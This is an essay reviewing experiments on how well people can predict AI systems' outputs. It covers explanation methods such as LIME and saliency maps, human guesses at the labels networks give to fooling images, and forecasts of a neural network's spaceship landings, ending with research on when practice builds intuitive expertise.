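In the sugar factory, the belief that more workers make more sugar is partly right. If the workforce stays at *w*, an output of *P* is followed by 2*w* − *P*, apart from the random steps and the limits at 1 and 12, so the two outputs average *w*. An observer who expected 8 units of sugar from 8 units of workers would be right about the average over many rounds but off by 2 in every round of the sequence 10, 6, 10, 6. The observer's mistake is to leave out the previous output, much as the observer of the vending machine left out the stock. When the previous output is included as a second input, the relationship is linear, with output rising with the number of workers and falling with the previous output.

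## Predicting a classifier after seeing sixteen of its decisions

Unlike the sugar factory, which follows one short formula, a neural network that sorts film reviews or census records has no rule short enough to write on a card. Researchers have instead developed many ways of explaining its decisions. To test whether an explanation works, they often ask people to predict the network's behaviour. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described two such tests. In *forward simulation*, a person gets an input and an explanation and must state the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one.

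Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the second test by altering the input themselves and asking people to predict the new output. This is easier to run on a large scale than collecting people's own edits. For the lending office, forward simulation would mean predicting the decision on application 201, while this version of counterfactual simulation would mean predicting the decision on application 200 if the applicant had earned a little more.

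Researchers still use both versions of the counterfactual test. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants change one attribute of a case to get a different prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies Hase and Bansal's version to language models. The researchers keep a passage but replace the question about it. The observer then predicts the model's new answer, once without and once with an explanation of the original answer.

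### Sixteen decisions, seen twice

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted neural networks that did one of two jobs. One job was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to judge from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The main networks were right on 81 percent of new reviews and 83 percent of new census records. The forward test had four phases:

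1. The student studied 16 inputs, each with its true label and the network's decision.
2. The student put these examples away and predicted the network's decisions on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The student went back to the same 16 examples, now with an explanation of each decision.
4. The student predicted the network's decisions on the same new inputs again.

The explanations covered only the 16 examples. In several earlier experiments, people received an explanation of the decision they had to predict, and many explanations reveal that decision.

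Hase and Bansal also had to stop students from scoring well through knowledge of the world alone. The income network is right 83 percent of the time, so a student who could tell what people really earn would predict it correctly 83 percent of the time without knowing anything about the network. To prevent this, they chose the test items so that the four possible combinations of truth and decision were equally common:

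| | Network answers "more than $50,000" | Network answers "$50,000 or less" |
|---|---|---|
| Person earns more than $50,000 | 25% | 25% |
| Person earns $50,000 or less | 25% | 25% |

A student who always gives the true label now matches the network in the top left and bottom right cells, and so scores 50 percent. Always answering "more than $50,000" also scores 50 percent. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the network's decision, so always predicting "no change" scores 50 percent too.

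Before seeing any explanations, students got 69.7 percent right in the forward test and 63.1 percent in the counterfactual test. Both scores are well above 50, but it isn't clear how much the 16 examples contributed. Balancing the items prevents a student who knows the true label from beating 50 percent by simply answering with it, but these students had to guess the label from the same facts as the network. A record of a married executive in his fifties may suggest a high income to both the student and the network, and if he earned little, both will make the same mistake. Students could therefore have beaten 50 percent by assuming that the network would judge as they did. The experiment didn't include a group that made predictions without seeing any examples, which would have shown how much this assumption raised the scores.

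Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the network's behaviour near one input by a weighted sum of features, and lists those with the largest weights. Anchor gives a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the decision almost always stays the same. The prototype method uses a network that classifies each input by its similarity to stored examples, and shows the closest one. The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the decision flips. The composite combines all four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw each kind of explanation. It groups the same predictions first by type of data and then by type of test. Bold marks statistically significant changes.

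| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Two of the 20 changes are significant at the 5 percent level, where about one would be expected if the explanations had no effect. The larger, for LIME on income records, has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 2 to 20 points. I take this as modest evidence that LIME helps with that kind of data. The other intervals are about as wide, so other methods may also help. Part of any gain in the forward test could come from studying the examples a second time, since no group restudied them without explanations. But the changes were small for most methods, so this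 probably made little difference.

An explanation can be accurate and still not help, as one counterfactual item shows. The network had rated a review positive that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". It rated an edited version negative, in which the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". Anchor's explanation of the first rating was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that the rating would probably stay positive as long as that word was there. The edit removed the word, so the rule no longer applied. LIME gave small weights to all five words it listed, including the three that the edit changed, so students had no reason to expect that changing them would flip the rating. After seeing some kind of explanation, students got this item right 7 times out of 13.

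### People and a program on the same task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained programs to do the same tasks as the participants in such experiments. Their aim was to let researchers discard unpromising explanations before paying people to test them. For the income task, they compared their program's accuracy with that of Hase and Bansal's students:

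| | Students | Program, 16 examples | Program, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70.7% | 82.3% | 88.7% |
| Anchor | 75.8% | 89.2% | 93.7% |
| LIME | 81.9% | 94.2% | 100% |

The students and the program were tested under conditions too different for the first row to show that people leave much of the information in sixteen examples unused. The students' 70.7 percent averages the forward and counterfactual tests, while the program did only forward simulation. In the counterfactual test, the students saw each record with the network's decision on it and then predicted the decision on an edited copy, rather than working from sixteen examples.

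The choice of test items probably matters more. Hase and Bansal balanced theirs, while Chen and colleagues sampled 250 records and describe no balancing. Without balancing, an observer who predicts the true labels scores as high as the model's accuracy, which was 83 percent for Hase and Bansal's network. And if a model answers "$50,000 or less" for four records in five, a predictor that always gives this answer scores 80 percent. The program's 82.3 percent may therefore be only slightly better than a simple baseline, whereas the students' 70.7 percent is about 20 points above their baseline. The program gained only 6.4 points with 1,000 examples instead of 16, which would make sense if most of its score came from something easy to learn.

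Chen and colleagues also trained their own income model, so the program and the students were not predicting the same system. The program went through its examples 350 times in training, while the students had to rely on memory, and some said they found it hard to retain what they had learned. Chen and colleagues warn against using the program's accuracy to forecast people's accuracy. They use it to rank explanations, and here the ranking is the same for the program and the students.

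Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own in which people and the program had much more similar conditions. Eighty online workers saw the height, length and price of pieces of furniture, and for each piece said whether a longer one would cost more. Behind each price was a model trained on a formula of this form:

price = 30 ± [(height − *a*)² − (length − *b*)²]

For each piece, the computer drew new values of *a* and *b* between 10 and 15 and chose the sign at random. With a plus sign, the price rises until the length reaches *b* and then falls, while with a minus sign it falls and then rises. Because all three change from piece to piece, the answers for other pieces are almost no help in predicting the next one. Participants practised on 15 pieces, with feedback after every five, and then answered 15 more without feedback.

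People without an explanation got 48.6 percent right, which is no better than guessing. The program got 55.6 percent with 16 examples and only 60.3 percent with 1,000, so people had missed very little in the examples. With LIME, the program got 94.5 percent from 16 examples and people got 69.4 percent. LIME's weight for length estimates whether the price rises or falls with length at that point, which is almost the answer. Many participants worked out how to use it but others did not, so the information people left unused was in the explanation rather than the record.

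### Predicting a baseball classifier's mistakes

Hase and Bansal's students saw only sixteen examples and got no feedback on their predictions. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 online workers tried to predict how a classifier would sort pictures into "baseball" and "not baseball". Most of the "not baseball" pictures showed other sports. Participants saw three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's answer and rated their confidence, and then learned the classifier's actual answer.

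The classifier is right on more than 90 percent of pictures in general, but Glasgow and colleagues chose the 20 pictures in each block so that it was right on 14. In each block, it missed three pictures of baseball and mistook three other pictures for baseball. A participant who always predicted that the classifier would be right would therefore score 14, or 70 percent. From the second block on, one group also saw the four pictures most similar to the target according to the features the classifier uses. The table gives the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

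| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Similar pictures added in blocks 2 and 3 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting a correct answer | 14 | 14 | 14 |

With feedback alone, the average score never reached 14. Participants who saw only the target picture labelled about 98 percent of the pictures correctly, so they could have scored nearly 14 by always predicting that the classifier would agree with them. They did worse because they often expected mistakes on the wrong pictures. An observer who knows that the classifier makes six mistakes in twenty, but has to pick the six at random, can expect a score of 14 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.3 = 11.6. The averages in the first block were only slightly higher.

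The group with similar pictures did significantly better than the other group and reached 14.3 in the last block (71.5 percent), about a third of a picture better than the simple strategy. This group had more information than the record alone, because the similar pictures came from the classifier's internal features. Some participants seemed to learn something real about the classifier. One of the better participants wrote that the field and the uniforms turned out to matter more than bats and gloves, while one who did badly wrote that only their confusion had changed.

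The similar pictures improved predictions when most of them belonged to the category the classifier chose, and worsened predictions when few did. They also affected how participants saw the target picture. Participants in this group labelled 98.9 percent of the pictures correctly in the first block, but only 92.4 and 93.4 percent in the next two. For one picture, 56 percent of them gave the right label, compared with 99 percent of the other group.

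### What explanations add and when they mislead

Unlike a list of outputs, an explanation can include information about why the system gave a particular output. Whether this helps depends on what the person has to predict. LIME was useful for the furniture because its explanations came close to showing whether the price would rise.

For images, the most common explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts that contributed most to the network's decision. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. With each image, participants saw 12 similar ones and the network's results on them. They predicted correctly 55.1 percent of the time without saliency maps and 60.7 percent with them. The examples stayed on the screen, so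 memory alone doesn't explain why people find such predictions difficult. The maps helped participants notice particular features that the network responded to, but this helped them little in predicting its response to a new image.

Saliency maps can also make predictions worse. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, gave online workers a picture and its correct label and told them that a program had mislabelled it. The workers had to pick the program's wrong label from five options. The other four options came at random from a list of 1,000 labels, which probably made the task easier. In the first experiment, workers chose correctly 81 percent of the time without saliency maps and 73 percent with them. A second experiment used the same pictures in both conditions but different workers, and accuracy fell from 73 percent without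 the maps to 63 percent with them.

The maps did harm mainly on two kinds of error. When the network confused an object with something that looks like it, the maps lowered accuracy from 87 to 71 percent in the first experiment and from 84 to 66 percent in the second. When the network relied on the background, as when it answered "shower curtain" for a picture of a bathroom with no curtain, the maps lowered accuracy from 75 to 54 percent and from 59 to 41 percent. They made no significant difference when the network had apparently responded to only part of an object. Shen and Huang did not test why the maps did harm. One possibility is that people do well on the first two kinds of error by asking what the object resembles or what usually belongs in such a scene, and that a map that blacks out most of the picture distracts them from those questions.

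People can also misread an explanation. Chen and colleagues gave some of their furniture participants explanations from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. A positive score for length means that this piece's length contributed to a high price, not that a longer piece would cost more. In a pilot study with fuller instructions about importance scores, several participants said they treated a positive score for length as a sign that the price would rise. In the final study, which had shorter instructions, people with SHAP got 41.4 percent right, with a 95 percent confidence interval entirely below 50 percent.

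These explanations differ in both format and accuracy. To separate the two, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, kept the format the same and varied only the accuracy. They showed 200 people jagged curves and told them that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. There was no AI, and the experimenters had instead added a peak to each curve in one class and a valley to each curve in the other, at a random place among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that supposedly decided the class, without showing whether it was a peak or a valley. For one group, the heatmap covered the right stretch. For the others, the experimenters moved it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped with that stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

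| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The difference in scores between the groups whose heatmaps were 100 and 85 percent correct was too uncertain to interpret, but the groups at 70 and 55 percent did clearly worse than the group at 100 percent. At 70 percent, the heatmap still covered 21 of the 30 points in the peak or valley, yet nobody in that group got more than 15 of the 20 curves right. Even with fully correct heatmaps, people tended either to do well or to stay near chance, and 23 of the 51 got at least 16 right. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule afterwards. Similarly, in the sugar factory, practice improved people's control but not their answers to questions. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether the inaccurate ones misled people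 or just didn't help.

Based on these experiments, I think an explanation improves prediction when it points to whatever will decide the new case and people can tell how to use it. It misleads people when it draws them away from a cue that was already working, as the saliency maps seem to have done with look-alike objects, or when the most natural way to read it is wrong, as with SHAP.

People are not good at telling which explanations help them. Hase and Bansal's students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system had made its decision. They gave the composite some of the highest ratings, although it did not clearly improve their predictions. There was no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59 percent of the participants with correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared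 with 40 percent of those whose heatmaps were 70 percent correct and 37 percent of those whose heatmaps were 55 percent correct. These last two groups predicted the AI's decisions little better than chance.

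## Predicting the labels a network gives to fooling images

The networks that Hase and Bansal used, for film reviews and income records, could each give only two answers, whereas AlexNet, an influential network that names the object in a photograph, has 1,000 labels to choose from. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it gives one of its labels to any picture, even one with no recognisable object. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used this to make *fooling images*, patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Their program changed images at random, kept the versions that the network labelled with more confidence, and repeated this many times. One version of the program produced regular patterns of stripes, curves and blobs. Another changed individual pixels and produced images like the static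 on an untuned television.

### Thinking like a machine

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can see anything in these patterns that lets them predict the labels. They ran eight online experiments, seven with 200 people each and one with 400. The researchers told participants that a machine looks at pictures and says what they are, sometimes with surprising answers, and asked them to "think like a machine" and guess its answer. Participants had no earlier pictures and answers to study, so they could go only by how each pattern looked. Hase and Bansal's experiment had no group like this.

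In the first experiment, participants saw 48 regular patterns one at a time. For each, they chose between AlexNet's label and a *foil*, a wrong label drawn at random from those of the other 47 patterns. They chose AlexNet's label 74 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

People may have chosen the network's labels for superficial reasons. AlexNet labelled one golden blob "bagel", and people might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" just because bagels are that colour. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a second experiment in which the foil was the network's second choice, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". In a third, they offered all 48 labels with every pattern. They also ran a version of the third experiment that asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

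In another experiment, participants saw eight images of visual static at once and picked the one that best matched a label such as "robin", which appeared beside five photographs of robins. The last three experiments used handwritten digits, photographs and computer models of solid objects that other researchers had altered to make a network misread them.

Zhou and Firestone gave the average share of correct choices only for the first experiment, but they published their data. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used those data to calculate the averages for the other experiments.

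| Pictures | Options | Correct choices | Guessing | Participants "above chance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns | Network's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 98% |
| Regular patterns | Network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% | 91% |
| Regular patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% |
| Regular patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% |
| Static | Eight pictures for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% |
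| Altered digits | Nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | Network's label and a random one | 73.5% | 50% | 87% |
| Objects with an altered surface | Network's label and a random one | 59.6% | 50% | 83% |

Asking people to think like a machine barely changed how often their labels matched AlexNet's. They matched on 10.1 percent of patterns when they tried to predict the network and on 10.0 percent when they just said what they saw. The simplest explanation is that they predicted the network's labels by assuming it would label the patterns as they did. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post that reanalyses the same data, notes that no further experiment tested whether people were doing this or had real insight into the machine.

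Some of the scores also depend less on the pictures than they seem to. In the digit experiment, according to the blog post, most people answered "8" whatever the machine's label was. In the static experiment, accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points with each of the eight labels. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in the preprint of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, suggested that people were getting used to such images and might improve with training. But all eight images stayed on the screen and each was the answer to only one label, so participants could also have improved by ruling out images they had already chosen.

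### Counting people and counting answers

The percentages in the last column of the table are much higher than the shares of correct choices because they are shares of people rather than answers. Zhou and Firestone preferred this measure because attention and motivation affect how many answers a person gets right. A participant counts as above chance if they matched the network more often than a guesser would on average, by any margin. With two options and 48 patterns, 25 matches are enough. With 48 options, a guesser gets one match on average, so two are enough, and the count also includes half of the people with exactly one. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the network on at least half of the patterns.

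Dujmović and colleagues calculated how blindfolded participants would do on this count. Each would pick one of 48 labels at random, 48 times:

- no matches: (47/48)⁴⁸ = 36.4 percent of participants
- exactly one match: 37.2 percent
- two or more matches: 26.4 percent

Adding half of the 37.2 percent to the 26.4 percent gives 45 percent. The reported 88 percent is far higher, so people did see something in the patterns, but that figure doesn't measure how often they were right.

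The blog post uses a stricter count, which includes only participants whose own scores were too high to attribute to chance. With two options and 48 patterns, that means at least 32 matches. The share of participants above chance falls from 98 to 81 percent in the first experiment, and from 91 to 31 percent in the second, where the foil was the network's second-ranked label.

The figures of 91 and 31 percent are compatible, because both are close to what the average score would produce. If every participant had a 62 percent chance of matching the network on each pattern, about 94 percent of them would match it on more than half of the patterns, and about 31 percent would match it on 32 or more. If they were all guessing, those shares would be 50 percent and 1.5 percent. Both reported figures are therefore well above chance, but neither is a good substitute for stating that people were right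 62 percent of the time.

### A bagel, a pinwheel and a doughnut

That 62 percent depends in turn on the foils. Suppose an observer can tell only that the golden blob resembles something round and yellow with a smooth edge. If the options are "bagel" and "pinwheel", the observer will always be right, because a pinwheel has blades. If they are "bagel" and "doughnut", the observer can't reject either and will be right half the time. With three foils, an observer who has learned no more than this from the picture scores 100 percent if the foils are all as poor as "pinwheel" and 25 percent if they are all as good as "doughnut".

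A rough model shows how far this kind of elimination could explain the results. Suppose an observer can't rule out a share *f* of the wrong labels, and guesses among whatever is left. With one random foil, the observer is certain to be right if the foil is one that he or she can rule out, and otherwise has an even chance:

score = (1 − *f*) + *f*/2 = 1 − *f*/2

A score of 74 percent gives *f* = 0.52. An observer can therefore do as well as Zhou and Firestone's participants by ruling out about half of the wrong labels, without ever recognising the right one. With *m* random foils, the formula becomes

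score = [1 − (1 − *f*)^(*m* + 1)] / [(*m* + 1) × *f*]

The table compares its results with people's scores. The figure for three foils comes from a later experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, which used ten of the same patterns.

| Random foils | Elimination only | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% (used to set *f*) | 74% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% |
| 47 | 4% | 10% |
| 999 | 0.2% | Not tested |

The model's prediction is close with three foils but too low with 47, so people must sometimes do more than eliminate labels. They may sometimes recognise the pattern, since a few look very much like their labels. The best example is a pattern that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence". When people were asked to choose from 48 labels to say what they saw, it was the only pattern for which most picked the network's label. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement with the network was not reliably above chance.

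People's choices also contain more information than the 10 percent reflects. When they predicted from a list of 48 labels, the network's label ranked ninth in popularity on average. Zhou and Firestone found it among the five most popular for 63 percent of the patterns, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. An observer who could name five labels instead of one would therefore do much better, though still by choosing from the list of 48.

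### Harder foils and different pictures

Zhou and Firestone had tried to make the task harder by using the network's second choice as the alternative label. Dujmović and colleagues thought this was a poor way to find a tempting wrong answer. A network that is more than 99 percent confident in "bagel" has less than 1 percent left for the other 999 labels, and its second choice need not be the one that people find most plausible.

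The researchers took ten of the patterns and chose three foils for each by eye, picking objects that shared some visible feature with the pattern. One pattern contains a glowing orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano". Its foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have such a curve. A hundred people chose between the network's label and these similar foils, and another hundred saw the same patterns with three random foils. Guessing would match the network 25 percent of the time in both groups. People with random foils matched it 49.8 percent of the time, and people with similar foils 28.5 percent, which is reliably above chance but by only 3.5 percentage points.

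The choice of picture matters as much. Nguyen and colleagues had made five patterns for each label, and the network labelled all five with the same high confidence. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people to pick the patterns that looked most and least like the labelled object. They then showed the most popular picks to new participants, who chose between the network's label and random alternatives. People who saw the best likenesses chose the network's label far more often than chance, while people who saw the worst chose it less often than chance. In their published exchange with reviewers, Dujmović and colleagues gave an example in which about 75 percent of people chose "tile roof" for one of that label's patterns, but only about 17 percent did for another.

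This makes it hard for an observer to generalise. Someone who had correctly predicted "tile roof" for the first pattern might conclude that the network recognises tile roofs much as people do. The second pattern would then surprise them, although the network had not changed.

For some kinds of fooling image, people do no better than guess. With ten labels to choose from, they matched the network on 26 percent of patterns made to fool an ImageNet network. For images made to fool a network that reads handwritten digits, they matched it on 13.5 percent of regular patterns and 10.4 percent of static, which is no different from guessing. Dujmović and colleagues also made static images of their own and asked people which of three contained a given object. Agreement was at chance overall and not reliably higher for any single image. Zhou and Firestone had found 29 percent agreement for static, but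 on close inspection their images had a small "object" near the middle, which may have helped.

To check whether these labels were just quirks of one network, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People still matched the networks well above chance when the foils were random, and below chance when the foils fitted the picture. Someone who knew how nine networks had labelled a pattern could have predicted the tenth network's label well, but people didn't get that knowledge from looking at the pattern.

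### The original authors' reply

*eLife* published the peer review of Dujmović and colleagues' paper, which names Firestone as a reviewer. One of the reviews is a long defence of the 2019 study by someone who writes as one of its authors. The reviewer argues that Zhou and Firestone wanted only to refute the claim that fooling images are "totally unrecognizable", and that any agreement above chance is enough for that. The reviewer compares this to testing whether a diet is totally ineffective. If 95 percent of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if nobody loses much. Agreement is also above chance in all eight experiments on the critics' own measure.

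Dujmović and colleagues answered that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that unrecognisable images are possible, and had themselves noticed that some become recognisable once a person knows the label. They also pointed to stronger statements in the 2019 paper, including that there was "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine and that the experiment with second-choice foils showed people can appreciate "deeper features" of the images. The results with harder foils cast doubt on that last claim.

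The reviewer's objection to those foils is more serious. If researchers choose labels that seem to them to fit a picture, other people are likely to find those labels tempting too. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged this risk and did not claim that agreement would be near chance with all 1,000 labels. After similar criticism of how they had picked the best and worst likenesses in an earlier draft, they ran the poll of 100 people and repeated the experiment.

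Both scores depend on the choice of foils, so neither 28.5 percent nor 74 percent measures people's true ability to predict the network. A researcher who looks for tempting foils can push almost any score down, while a random foil is usually easy to reject. The fairest reference point is the network's own list of labels. AlexNet gave the label "volcano" when "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" were also available, and an observer who wants to predict it has to reject them too. By that standard, the critics have the stronger case about how well people can predict the labels, though Zhou and Firestone are right that the pictures give people some information about them.

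The reviewer accepted that people did no better than chance on the static the critics had generated, and suggested that human eyes may be too weak to detect what the network responds to. This may be true of static, but it is less likely to explain the result for the two "tile roof" patterns, which came from the same program.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

A multiple-choice test shows that people can rank the options they are given. Predicting a system's output requires producing the answer, which is harder unless the options include every possible output. Hase and Bansal's forward simulation met that condition because there were only two possible outputs. With AlexNet, a choice between two labels leaves out 998 others. Shen and Huang's experiment has the same limitation, since people picked each wrong label from a list of five.

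Neither Zhou and Firestone nor their critics scored people on naming the network's label without a list. In the preprint, Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that people could do this easily. They compared the task to seeing a dog in a cloud. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but the network cannot make that distinction and must give its best-fitting label. Once someone suggests "bagel", people can see the resemblance in the golden blob, but they might have thought of a coin or the sun first.

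Zhou and Firestone also pointed out that the situation sometimes limits the possible labels to a short list. A person who notices odd marks on a speed-limit sign, and wonders how a self-driving car will read it, has only a few numbers to consider. To predict the car's reading, the person may only need to rank those numbers, provided that the car's network can't also mistake the sign for something else.

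## Predicting whether a human or a neural network will land a spaceship

When a system has only two possible outputs, researchers don't have to pick foils for observers to choose between. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether a spaceship in a video game would land successfully when either a neural network or a person was flying it. This let the researchers test whether a network is harder to predict than a person. Because the observers had already played the game, the experiment could also test whether people who are good at a task are better at predicting how others will do at it.

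### Two pilots with different styles

In the game Lunar Lander, the player fires the ship's engines from the keyboard and has a limited time to land between two flags. Kandul and colleagues recruited 119 students in Zurich. After a few examples of successful and failed landings, each student played 30 rounds and saw the result of each. Most students never landed the ship, and the average success rate was 10.5 percent.

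The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by a neural network and 20 by a human pilot. Each recording stopped at a random point between 50 and 75 percent of the way through, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. A correct guess could earn 8 Swiss francs, but the students did not find out which guesses were correct.

Predicting the human pilot was the comparison task. Both pilots' recordings had the same sequence of successes and failures, so the baselines matched. Networks usually become much better at this game than people, so Kandul and colleagues adapted the game until the network did only as well as the human.

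The two pilots still flew differently. People often steadied the ship over the centre and then brought it down between the flags. The network tended to take the ship outside the flags and then slide it along the ground into the space between them. It had developed this style over many practice games, in which its only goal was to land successfully as often as possible.

One group of students knew which pilot was flying. The table shows how often their predictions were correct. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures, using the landings' 60 percent success rate.

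| | Successful landings | Failed landings | All landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the network | 61.6% | 54.2% | 58.6% |
| Predicting the human | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Always guessing "success" | 100% | 0% | 60% |

For the network, the students' overall score is 0.6 × 61.6 + 0.4 × 54.2 = 58.6 percent. Kandul and colleagues found that the students' scores were significantly higher than 50 percent, the score expected from coin tosses. But they also note that a student who always guessed "success" would have been right 60 percent of the time. The students did no better than that when predicting the network.

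The students did know something about the network's landings, just as Finley knew something about tornadoes. They guessed "success" for 61.6 percent of the network's successes and 45.8 percent of its failures, which gives a score of 0.16 on Peirce's measure. The score for the human pilot is 0.36, so the students could tell successes from failures for both pilots, but less than half as well for the network. They guessed "success" only about 55 percent of the time and would have been right more often if they had guessed it more. They had little reason to, since nobody told them the results and most of their own attempts had failed.

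### Why the network was harder to predict

The students who did not know which pilot was flying showed nearly the same gap, scoring 58.2 percent for the network and 65.8 percent for the human. Prejudice about machines therefore can't explain the difference, and Kandul and colleagues attribute it to the pilots' flying styles.

The styles could matter in two ways. The students may have misread an approach that looked wrong to them but was normal for the network. Or the recordings may have contained less information about how the network's landings would end, because a ship that still has to slide into place may not have made its decisive manoeuvre when the recording stops. Even someone who had watched the network for years would then find it hard to predict. The comparison task can't separate these explanations, but a program trained on the same recordings could help by showing how much of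 the outcome an observer could have foreseen, as Chen and colleagues' program did for furniture prices.

A similar question about what scores measure applies to programs that monitor an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) and predict partway through whether it will fail. Such a program can score well by recognising which tasks are hard, without using any information from the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore examines how much of the score remains when the successful and failed runs come from the same model on the same task.

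Kandul and colleagues also used only one network and one human pilot. A network that first steadied the ship over the centre might have been as easy to predict as the human pilot.

### Better pilots were more confident but no more accurate

After making their predictions, the students estimated how many of the 20 they had got right for each pilot, with a bonus for a close estimate. Their estimates were roughly 61 percent for both pilots. This was close to their actual score for the network but too low for the human, so the students had not noticed that the network was harder to predict.

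Kandul and colleagues then compared these figures with how well each student had flown. If *s* is the share of the 30 rounds in which a student landed the ship, their regression gives approximately

share correct = 0.59 + 0.01*s* (plus 0.09 for the human pilot)

share the student expected = 0.59 + 0.23*s*

By these formulas, a student who landed half the time expects to get about 70 percent of predictions right, and one who never landed expects 59 percent. Their actual scores differ by only half a point, and both are right about 64 percent of the time, averaged over predictions about the human and the neural network. Students who never landed therefore slightly underestimated themselves, while those who landed more than about one time in five overestimated themselves. The link between skill and confidence was somewhat weaker, but remained, when Kandul and colleagues took age, gender and education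 into account.

The estimate of how skill affects accuracy is more precise than one might expect, given how poorly the students flew. Its standard error is 0.03, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.07. Even a student who landed every time would probably be no more than 7 percentage points more accurate than one who never landed. This assumes that accuracy changes linearly with skill, and the few students who landed often had a large influence on the fitted line.

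The regression also estimates a single effect of participants' skill on predictions of both the human and the network. If participants who flew better had learned to recognise landings that resembled their own, they might have predicted the human more accurately and the network less accurately, and the two effects would have cancelled out.

It is even harder to say what would happen if people received flying lessons. Kandul and colleagues did not assign skill at random, and students who landed well may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their confidence, such as how much they played video games. All the students played 30 rounds, so there was no unpractised group for comparison. The "skilled" students were beginners who had done well, not experts. Kandul and colleagues recommend that future experiments change people's skill through training and then measure how well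 they predict.

### What practice has to include

Practising a task doesn't always teach people to make good judgements about it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when it does. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. There must be cues with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must have a chance to learn them through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

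Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. In a study by Philip Tetlock that Kahneman and Klein cite, experienced experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. More practice would not have helped them much if there were no cues to learn.

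The students in Zurich got rapid, clear feedback on their flying but none on their predictions. Even the feedback on flying was one-sided, because most of them never landed successfully. The experiment therefore shows that a little skill at flying did not by itself make the students good at predicting. It does not show whether they could have learned to predict the network if they had seen how its landings ended.

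Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who are skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others. They call this fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable (money that customers owe) but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Flying a spaceship and predicting whether someone else will land it may also be separate skills. Similarly, the managers of the simulated sugar factory could hit their target without knowing how the factory would respond in other situations.

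People find it hard to tell where their own expertise stops. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than on how good it is. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. Something like this may have happened to the better pilots in Zurich. They had a clearer idea of how a landing should go, and a recording that matched or contradicted it may have made the outcome seem obvious.

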